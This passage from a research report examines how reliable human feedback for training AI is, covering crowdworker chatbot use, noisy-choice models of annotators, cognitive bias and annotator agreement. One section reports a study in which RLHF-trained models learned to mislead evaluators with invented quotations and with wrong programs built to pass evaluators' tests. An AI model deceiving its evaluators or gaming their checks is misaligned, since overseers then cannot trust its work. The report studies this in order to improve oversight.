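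The same group soon repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. They also tested ways to discourage chatbot use, such as showing the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy it (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Two years later, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy on both platforms (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*). They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

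| Date | Platform | Task and conditions | People | Estimated AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summary | 44 | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summary | 168 | 33–35% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summary, second round | about 80 | 28% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summary, with a direct request not to use AI and the text as an image | about 80 | 16% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey | 49 | 84% |
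| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |

Summarising a medical abstract is more tedious than giving a one-sentence opinion about drones, and the studies detected AI in different ways, so these figures don't show that AI use fell on Prolific and rose on Mechanical Turk. The 2025 difference between platforms is more convincing because Xu and Malkin used the same survey on both. But 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same people answering repeatedly. The drop from 8 percent to zero after a request not to use AI amounts to four people and could easily be due to chance.

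Asking people whether they used AI is not enough to detect it. In the 2023 trial, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. Disabling copying and pasting can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

Paid AI training work has the same problem. Cox reported on September 22, 2026 that contractors helping to train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that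 it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

The article gives no rate, and the contractors it describes mainly rated and criticised responses, so it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations. But writing a full answer takes more work than scoring one, so the temptation is probably at least as strong.

### Why contaminated answers look reliable

Suppose ten people calculate the tenant's total increase on their own. Six get 44 percent and the other four each make a different mistake, so two people chosen at random agree 33 percent of the time. Suppose instead that eight of the ten copy a weak chatbot that gives 40 percent, while the other two get 44. Agreement rises to 64 percent, but the majority answer is wrong.

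A good chatbot would give 44 percent, and everyone would agree on the right answer. But the developer would learn nothing from the eight people who copied the chatbot's answer, because asking it once would give the same information. Even asking it ten times would give the developer something closer to one judgment than to ten independent ones.

Veselovsky and colleagues measured this loss of variety in summaries, using a score that is higher when texts are more similar. Summaries that their classifier labelled as AI-written scored 45.6 percent, while those it labelled as human scored 27.1 percent. In the drone survey, flagged answers were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. About 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so duplicate accounts may explain some of the greater similarity.

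The lost variety included things people wanted. Unflagged participants asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as flagged ones. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, six of them Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist, and many named a relative or friend.

Quality checks may not catch AI-written answers, since these can score well. Among the 2023 summaries, those labelled as AI-written kept 40 percent of the essential keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31 percent for those labelled as human. A developer who wants good summaries might reasonably prefer the AI-written ones, but one who wants to teach a model something new gains little if annotators copy that model's own answers. If they copy another company's model, the new model may learn that model's mistakes.

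Catching AI use is difficult. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and 28 of those had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. OpenAI's reviewers also look for fast work, according to Cox. But flagged participants in the drone survey took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds versus 372), though the difference could be due to chance.

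An internal document tells OpenAI's reviewers not to use automatic detectors of AI-written text, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. This could count against good annotators, because developers who follow LIMA's example ask for one consistent, polished style, and a person who writes that way well may look like someone who used a chatbot.

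## Measuring the noise of different channels on one scale

Researchers measure the reliability of these channels in different ways, such as kappa for ratings and comparisons and overlapping spans for edits. These figures can't be compared. Robotics researchers have proposed putting all channels on one scale by treating every piece of feedback as a noisy choice.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

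Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assume that a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set. Each option has a reward, a number for how good it is by that person's own standards, and the person is more likely to pick options with higher rewards:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × reward).

We turn these values into probabilities by dividing each one by the sum over all the options. The rationality parameter, β, describes how closely the choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

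With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β added. If response B's reward is one point higher than response A's, people pick B 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 88 percent of the time at β = 2.

The kinds of feedback differ in their sets of options.

| Feedback | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two responses on the screen |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made to the response |
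| Demonstration | Every response the person could have produced |
| Thumbs up or down | What the model did, or what the person expected it to do |

The last row reflects experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on whether it did better or worse than they expected, so the same behaviour could earn a thumbs-up early in training and a thumbs-down later.

The developer knows what the options were in a comparison but has to guess them for a demonstration, and a wrong guess distorts the result. An annotator who doesn't know that percentage increases compound could not have written the landlord letter with 44 percent in it. A developer who assumes that this letter was an option will wrongly conclude that the annotator prefers 40 percent.

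The number of options also affects how often people make mistakes, so two channels with the same β can have very different error rates. Suppose one of 100 possible letters has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. At β = 1, a person writes the best letter 2.7 percent of the time. β would have to be about 5.6 for them to write it 73 percent of the time.

### Estimating β

Choices alone don't reveal β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. Someone with a β of 2 who sees a one-point gap behaves exactly like someone with a β of 1 who sees a two-point gap. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, solve this by fixing the reward in advance:

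1. Give a person a known reward, such as a table of points, and ask them to treat it as their goal.
2. Ask for feedback and record each choice.
3. Calculate the reward of every option the person had.
4. Find the value of β that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose someone makes 20 comparisons between options that differ by one point, and picks the better option 15 times. The estimate of β is ln(15/5), or 1.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1. If they had been right all 20 times, β would have no finite estimate, because a higher value would always fit better. Questions so easy that the person gets them all right can therefore give only a lower bound on β.

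This procedure measures how well people pursue a goal someone else has given them. An annotator who judges a letter must also work out what they want from it, so their β could well be lower. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to give people a known reward outside simple tasks.

### People who demonstrated and compared

Ghosal and colleagues tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. The task used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. Each colour was worth a known number of points per step, and reaching the bottom-right corner was worth 250. For each of five tables of point values, participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons, or 25 of each in total.

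Participants gave demonstrations by steering a marker across the grid with the arrow keys. The marker moved six steps per second and kept going in the same direction if they didn't press anything. For comparisons, they looked at two finished paths and had no time limit. The screen listed how many steps each path had spent on each colour.

The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the tables, then used it to infer the fifth table from that person's feedback on it. They compared how many points a system would lose by following the inferred table with how many it would lose if they assumed that β was 1.

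| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Smaller loss | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| The learner chose which kind to request | Smaller loss | 0.0001 |

The paper doesn't give the estimates of β, so we don't know how much the two channels differed in noise. It reports only that people's comparisons were almost perfect, which left little to gain from fitting β. The p-values may also be too small, because the 35 results came from only seven people.

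The contrast between channels is hard to interpret. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations difficult because they were testing whether fitting β helps, not which channel is better. Participants also gave all 25 demonstrations first, so they had more practice with the grid when they made comparisons but may have been more tired. And because the step counts were on screen, they could work out the better path by multiplication. The experiment shows that an awkward interface can make demonstrations noisy. To show that people are generally worse at demonstrating, it would need a random task order and similar time limits for both tasks.

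### What a wrong β does to the learned reward

Suppose a developer thinks a person is equally likely to value a warm letter one point more or one point less than a curt one. The person then picks the warm letter once.

| Assumed β | Probability that the person values warmth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99% |

If the choice was a mistake, a developer who assumed a β of 5 is now almost certain of the wrong answer, while one who assumed 0.2 has barely changed their estimate and can still learn from the next few choices.

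Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they simulated people with a known β. Overestimating β led to much worse behaviour. Underestimating it made the learned reward values less accurate but hardly affected the resulting behaviour. They therefore advise developers who are unsure of β to guess low.

A low guess for β can still do harm when the learner also decides which feedback to request. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway through its path. A learner that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how reliable comparisons were, so it chose worse questions and learned a worse reward.

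### How much perfect feedback could reveal

A channel can be highly reliable and still provide little information. For example, a thumbs-up from someone who never makes a mistake doesn't show what was good about the response.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that, in terms of information alone, unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Demonstrations show only the best path from each starting point, while comparisons can rank any two paths, including two mediocre ones. Perfect demonstrations would show that the best landlord letter is warm and has the right total, but not whether a warm letter with the wrong total is better than a curt letter with the right one.

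The proof assumes that people never make mistakes (β is infinite), so it can't show which channel is more reliable. It also assumes unlimited feedback. When the researchers allowed only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. The choice of questions also matters. In a simulated environment with lava, randomly chosen comparisons worked worse than emergency stops, because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

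Noise can make demonstrations less informative than comparisons. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative when β was low, meaning the feedback was noisy, even if β was the same for both channels.

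An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person cares only about a letter's warmth or only about its length. The developer doesn't know which, or whether the person wants more or less of it. That leaves four possibilities, so the developer is missing two bits of information. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit. The person could write any of 100 letters: one very warm, one very cold, one very long, one very short and 96 ordinary ones. The letter they would like best has a reward of 1, its opposite −1, and the rest 0.

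| β | Bits from one demonstration | Bits from the best single comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| No mistakes | 2 | 1 |

When β is low, the person will usually write one of the 96 ordinary letters, so we learn nothing about their taste. In a comparison, we can leave those letters out and ask only about, say, the very warm one and the very cold one.

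### Simulated noise in six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested how noise affects six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The feedback came from software, not people. A program that knew the true reward produced the ratings and comparisons, and well-trained agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections. The other two kinds were descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups.

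Without noise, several kinds of feedback worked about as well as comparisons or better, and descriptions generally worked best. When the researchers added increasingly large random errors, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with but lost less of it, and those learned from descriptions were also robust to the errors.

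This doesn't show that people demonstrate more reliably than they compare, because the researchers decided how much noise to add. For ratings, they set it relative to the ten-point scale, and for demonstrations, relative to the usual variation in positions and movements. Nobody knows whether the same setting represents equally careless people in both cases. The training method may also have protected demonstrations. The reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour, and even a shaky demonstration is easy to tell from random movement. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic noise levels. (Their noise formulas also use β for the size of the errors, so a higher β there means less reliable feedback.)

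A small study suggests that training can tolerate some noise in human ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers knew each clip's true reward. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, which a simulated rater would not do. Agents trained on the human ratings still performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

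### Time and mental effort

The noisy-choice model leaves out the burden on the person giving feedback. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured this burden with 144 online participants. Half worked with a spacecraft-landing game and half with photo captions. Everyone gave four kinds of feedback, in an order balanced across participants. They demonstrated (by flying the lander or typing a one-word caption), gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two options, and marked the best part of a flight or the part of a photo that best justified a caption.

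| | Lander game | Photo captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental effort, as people rated it | Marking highest; comparing higher than rating | Marking highest |
| Time | Marking longest, then comparing | Marking longest |
| Confidence | Higher for demonstrating and rating than for comparing and marking | Highest for demonstrating, then rating |
| Favourite | Demonstrating | Rating |

These results don't support the common belief that comparing is the easiest way to give feedback. In the lander game, comparing probably took longer partly because people had to watch two videos. Koppol and colleagues had expected demonstrations to be demanding because there are so many possible responses, but they suggest that people take shortcuts, such as not considering every word they know when they caption a photo. If so, the noisy-choice model's set of options for a demonstration is much larger than the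 set people consider.

A second measure of mental effort gave different results. Participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower reactions should mean that the main task takes up more attention. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking photos, which they had rated the hardest. Marking also took the longest, which may have given them more time to respond to the circle.

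The study didn't measure accuracy, and confidence is a poor substitute for it. The annotators who skimmed the landlord letter would probably have felt confident too. The demonstrations were also very short, so the results may not apply to expert answers that take two hours to write. Shah and colleagues' experiment on city distances and other tasks recorded both time and accuracy, but only for scores and comparisons.

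The total effort also depends on how many judgments a developer needs. Yes-or-no ratings are quick, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training requires more of them because each contains so little information. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair of options required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 within the 30-minute limit and became severely tired. A questionnaire took them 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and feedback in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. However, this overstates the effort comparisons require, because an efficient sorting method could rank the same 18 options with fewer than 60 comparisons if the answers were consistent.

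Better tools can also reduce the work. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave 86.7 percent more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of behaviours instead of single pairs. As with OpenAI's rankings, though, preferences from one judgment of a group aren't independent, so the gain in information may be smaller.

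### When people's errors are systematic

The noisy-choice model assumes that people are always more likely to pick a better option than a worse one, and that a mistake today doesn't make the same mistake more likely tomorrow. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models are too simple. (The title refers to the technical name for the formula.)

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the rewards are known, the Boltzmann rationality model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each earlier walk as an independent mistake. They tested this model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, and report that in some environments it predicts human behaviour no better than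 a random baseline.

Their alternative applies the same formula to habits. It assumes that a person makes one noisy choice among whole ways of playing and then sticks to it, so each move helps to predict the next. This predicted people's moves about as well as a model trained on far more human data. Annotators can have habits too. Someone who never checks the arithmetic in a letter will make the same mistake each time they are asked, which will make them look reliable.

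A lower β can compensate for some systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who paid too much attention to extreme moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. They measured regret, which is 0 if the system behaves as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than chance. For a person who was both short-sighted and too focused on extremes, average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases. Fitting β did not help when the person was too optimistic.

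*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating biased people as merely noisy did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one farther away. The noisy-choice model will infer that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. A learner that accounted for the person's short-sightedness wouldn't make this mistake. These results also come from simulations, so they show what effects biases could have but not how common the biases are among annotators.

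In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case. They used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The original language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. After training on the simulated preferences with a fixed β, it did so less than 2 percent of the time, whichever value they used.

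The formula shows why changing β didn't help. If people prefer the biased answer three to one, its inferred reward is higher by ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 points at β = 1 and 2.2 points at β = 0.5. A different β changes the size of the gap, but the biased answer always gets the higher reward.

Horter and colleagues gave each preference its own β and lowered it wherever an AI judge flagged a likely bias. The trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time. The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each bias. Compared with training at a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for biases the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four biases on which the judge did little better than guessing.

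Testing these annotators on questions with known rewards would give a best-fitting β of 0, because they pick the worse answer more often than the better one. Someone who answers at random would get the same β, so the test would show that something was wrong but not what. The annotators' choices are still informative, since a developer who reversed every one of them would be right three times out of four.

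## How reliability changes with task difficulty

An annotator's β varies from task to task. The same person may judge one response almost perfectly and the next no better than chance. A task can be hard because the responses are close in quality, because the answer takes a lot of work to check, or because people disagree about what makes an answer good.

### Three kinds of difficulty

| Difficulty | Example | What helps |
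| --- | --- | --- |
| The responses are close in quality | Both letters to the landlord give 44 percent, and one is slightly better organised | More votes |
| The answer is costly to check | A letter cites a law that caps rent increases, and the annotator would have to look it up | More time or better tools |
| The criterion is contested | One letter threatens to move out and the other appeals for sympathy | A clearer question |

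More votes help only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows how often a majority is right if annotators judge independently.

| Annotators | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

When two responses are close in quality, random errors lower each annotator's accuracy towards 50 percent but not below it, so adding votes gradually reveals the better one. But if a tenant's letter cites a law that doesn't exist and most annotators don't check, adding votes makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong response. If people disagree about whether the tenant should threaten to leave, more votes only give a more precise estimate of how opinion is split.

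### Answers that take too long to check

The best-known experiment on answers that take a lot of effort to check is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes per question. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

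The researchers trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the passages, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
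| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although its answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on passages both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's invented quotations were more convincing, and its wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

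Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they repeated the general-preferences version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the training code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

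*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies also have to shorten inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people can't check a long article for every answer.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about human evaluators less. The evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive, regardless of how the model had learned to write them.

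A later study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), offers similar evidence without shortened passages, though its judges were AI models. It followed a small open model through its training on school mathematics and examined wrong answers that the judges had accepted without seeing the reasoning. When shown the reasoning, the judges caught 71.7 percent of these errors before the model's preference training and 60.2 percent afterwards. The model also made fewer mistakes after this training, so the remaining ones may simply have been subtler.

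### More votes or better tools

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both remedies on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had 475 people judge whether sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were accurate. Raters could search the web and took a little over two minutes per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time, and majority votes of about five ratings per sentence were right 80.6 percent of the time. If every rating had an independent 75.1 percent chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual figure was well below that, presumably because many people made mistakes on the same sentences.

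Some tools helped more. The researchers gave human raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy over the whole dataset from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, with the AI's verdicts used for all the other sentences. This implies that human accuracy on the 280 rose from 71 to about 85 percent. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied too much on the AI. The evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice.

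*To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 study, reports a similar problem. Participants checked an AI's answers, 70 percent of which were correct, against either the source document or supporting information from a language model. Those with the model's support were much worse at catching wrong answers, by 1.18 standard deviations. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, probably because people who accept more answers also accept more of the correct ones. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

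### Why agreement can stay high

If none of the annotators has time to look up laws, they will all approve the letter that cites a made-up one and agree perfectly. Agreement can also rise as accuracy falls, so anyone who monitors only agreement may think that the evaluators have improved. In the general-preferences version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. By the earlier formula for two-way choices, their agreement on wrong answers would have risen from 50 to 58 percent.

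Evaluators may also use the same shortcuts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who assessed AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Evaluators who judge support by the number of citations will agree about which answer looks better supported, whether or not the citations support it.

High agreement can also hide disagreement about the few items that matter most. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged 908 comments from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. They agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8 percent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. These figures imply that the scientists considered about 89 percent of comments correct, so chance alone would produce 80 percent agreement. If both scientists in a pair were equally critical, they both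 rejected only about a fifth of the comments that at least one of them rejected. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, is 0.82 for the same judgments. AC1 describes agreement on the typical comment fairly, but kappa is more useful to a developer who wants to find the mistaken ones.

### How often professionals agree

Professional work can combine all three kinds of difficulty. The experts in *GDPval* judged work that takes a professional seven hours on average, and they considered style and format as well as accuracy. They agreed 71 percent of the time.

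In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), evaluators judged AI models' attempts at remote-work projects. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept the work, but only 56.9 percent of the time when they compared two attempts and could call a tie. They rarely made opposite choices (5.9 percent). Acceptance may have been easier to judge because much of the work was plainly unacceptable. If evaluators rejected 97 percent of it, for example, chance alone would give 94 percent agreement. The researchers expect agreement on acceptance to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

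HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle health questions. Physicians judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Nearly every case had two physicians, so a pair agreed about 77 percent of the time. Physicians also marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36.

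| Source | Question | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better? | 71% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Would a client accept this? | 94% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Which attempt is better, or are they equal? | 57% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does the response meet this medical criterion? | about 77% |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Is this review comment correct? | 86% |
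| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant is it, on three levels? | 60% |

Yes-or-no questions have the highest figures, partly because chance agreement on them is higher.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger set of medical judgments, collected in China. Two groups of physicians each made the same 82,500 decisions about whether responses from 11 AI models met specific criteria. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and equals 1 when the groups agree completely.

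In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.2 had the best benchmark score and the second-highest agreement (0.81), while Kimi K2.5 had the lowest agreement (0.71), so agreement didn't simply fall as models improved. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician might give credit for an implied warning while another wanted it stated explicitly. However, the number of physicians who judged each model varied widely, so some of the differences between models may be due to differences between the physicians.

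### Contested criteria

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of annotator disagreement in the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets into ten categories. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators. Their preferences diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs, and the weighted kappa for agreement between annotators was 0.268.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
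| --- | --- | --- |
| The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160 percent because many disagreements had more than one cause. The causes suggest different remedies. More time could settle some disputes about errors, and clearer wording would help where annotators had interpreted the request differently. A rule about length would only override some annotators' preferences.

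The table has no category for pairs that are too close to call. The researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, but some of the remaining disagreements could be noise. Almost any two responses differ in length and format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually find one there, and the shares for style may be too high.

Disagreement about safety can be deeper. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses on several factors. The reliability of a single expert's score was below 0.40 on every factor, and only 0.087 for whether the AI kept appropriate boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. Krippendorff's alpha for that factor was −0.203, so the experts agreed less than they would by chance. When one scored a response high, the others tended to score it low, because they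 had different clinical views of what an AI should do.

A developer would need about 42 such experts to reach a reliability of 0.8, by the usual formula for averaging. The average would then be stable, but it would depend on how many experts from each school of thought the developer had hired. Three experts are too few to show how common each view is.

A clearer question can reduce disagreement caused by missing information. Separately from the grading, physicians had labelled some HealthBench requests by the kind of uncertainty involved.

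| Uncertainty in the request | Cases on which physicians split |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

When medicine has no settled answer, physicians may be able to agree that a response should say so. Agreement is harder when someone hasn't mentioned their age or other symptoms, because one physician will want the chatbot to ask and another will accept a sensible assumption. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that labels for these two kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so better-written requests would leave most of the disagreement in place.

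### How each channel responds

The mechanisms described so far suggest how each kind of difficulty should affect each channel.

| | Close in quality | Costly to check | Contested criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Scores tie, or fall either side of a cutoff by chance | People approve plausible errors | The average hides the split |
| Comparison | Choices are nearly random | An error gets through unless the other response exposes it | The majority's taste wins |
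| Edit | Little effect | Errors that the editor misses stay in | Each editor imposes a taste |
| Demonstration | No effect, since there is nothing to compare | The writer may make the same error | Each writer imposes a taste |

The evidence is most direct for ratings and comparisons, where the studies above measured people's accuracy or agreement. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether an answer was correct, and say that other forms of feedback might be more reliable when errors are persuasive. Editing requires close reading, which might expose an invented law, but translators who edited without highlights still fixed only 44 percent of planted errors. Those were translation errors, so the result may not apply to false claims backed by a persuasive argument.

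*ClinConsensus* offers indirect evidence about demonstrations. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of its cases, and other physicians checked them against the 30 criteria that experts had set for each case. The answers met 10.2 criteria on average, or 34 percent. Some of the missing points may have seemed too obvious to write down, and an answer that met all 30 would be long. Even so, an expert's answer can leave out much of what other experts consider important, and a model that imitates it will learn to leave out the same things.

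Researchers could compare the four kinds of feedback directly by planting the same hard-to-find errors in a set of answers and giving people equal time to rate, compare or edit them, while others write answers from scratch.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Developers often justify ratings and comparisons by saying that people can recognise a good answer even when they couldn't write one. Judging professional work is quicker than doing it. A *GDPval* task takes about seven hours to do, while the experts' first reviews took 109 minutes on average. The physicians' answers in *ClinConsensus* also fit the claim, since experts could list 30 things an answer should contain more easily than their colleagues could write an answer containing them.

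But people can judge quickly and still be wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, and evaluators had only three minutes. After training on judgments of similar arguments, the model misled them so often that 58.5 percent of their verdicts were wrong. They had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been more accurate. The task was within people's ability, since the correct answers came from readers who had no time limit.

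Zhu and colleagues compared judging a solution with something closer to producing one. Nineteen undergraduates assessed a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the final answer and largely had to solve the problem themselves, and 80.9 percent of the time when they could also read the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that having a solution to judge made the task easier.

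Judging an answer has a clear advantage over writing one when a quick check settles the matter, as with the total in the landlord letter. Without such a check, an annotator can reject an answer after finding one mistake, but can safely approve it only after ruling out every serious one. Someone who writes the answer at least knows which claims they looked up and which they guessed, but a person judging a fluent answer can't tell.

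## How reliability depends on who the annotator is

Some annotators can spot a mistake in a fluent answer that others would find only by looking things up. A housing lawyer might notice immediately that a tenant's letter cites a law that doesn't exist. But recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in 2026, so developers need to know when one expert is worth more than several cheaper annotators.

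### When a few non-experts match an expert

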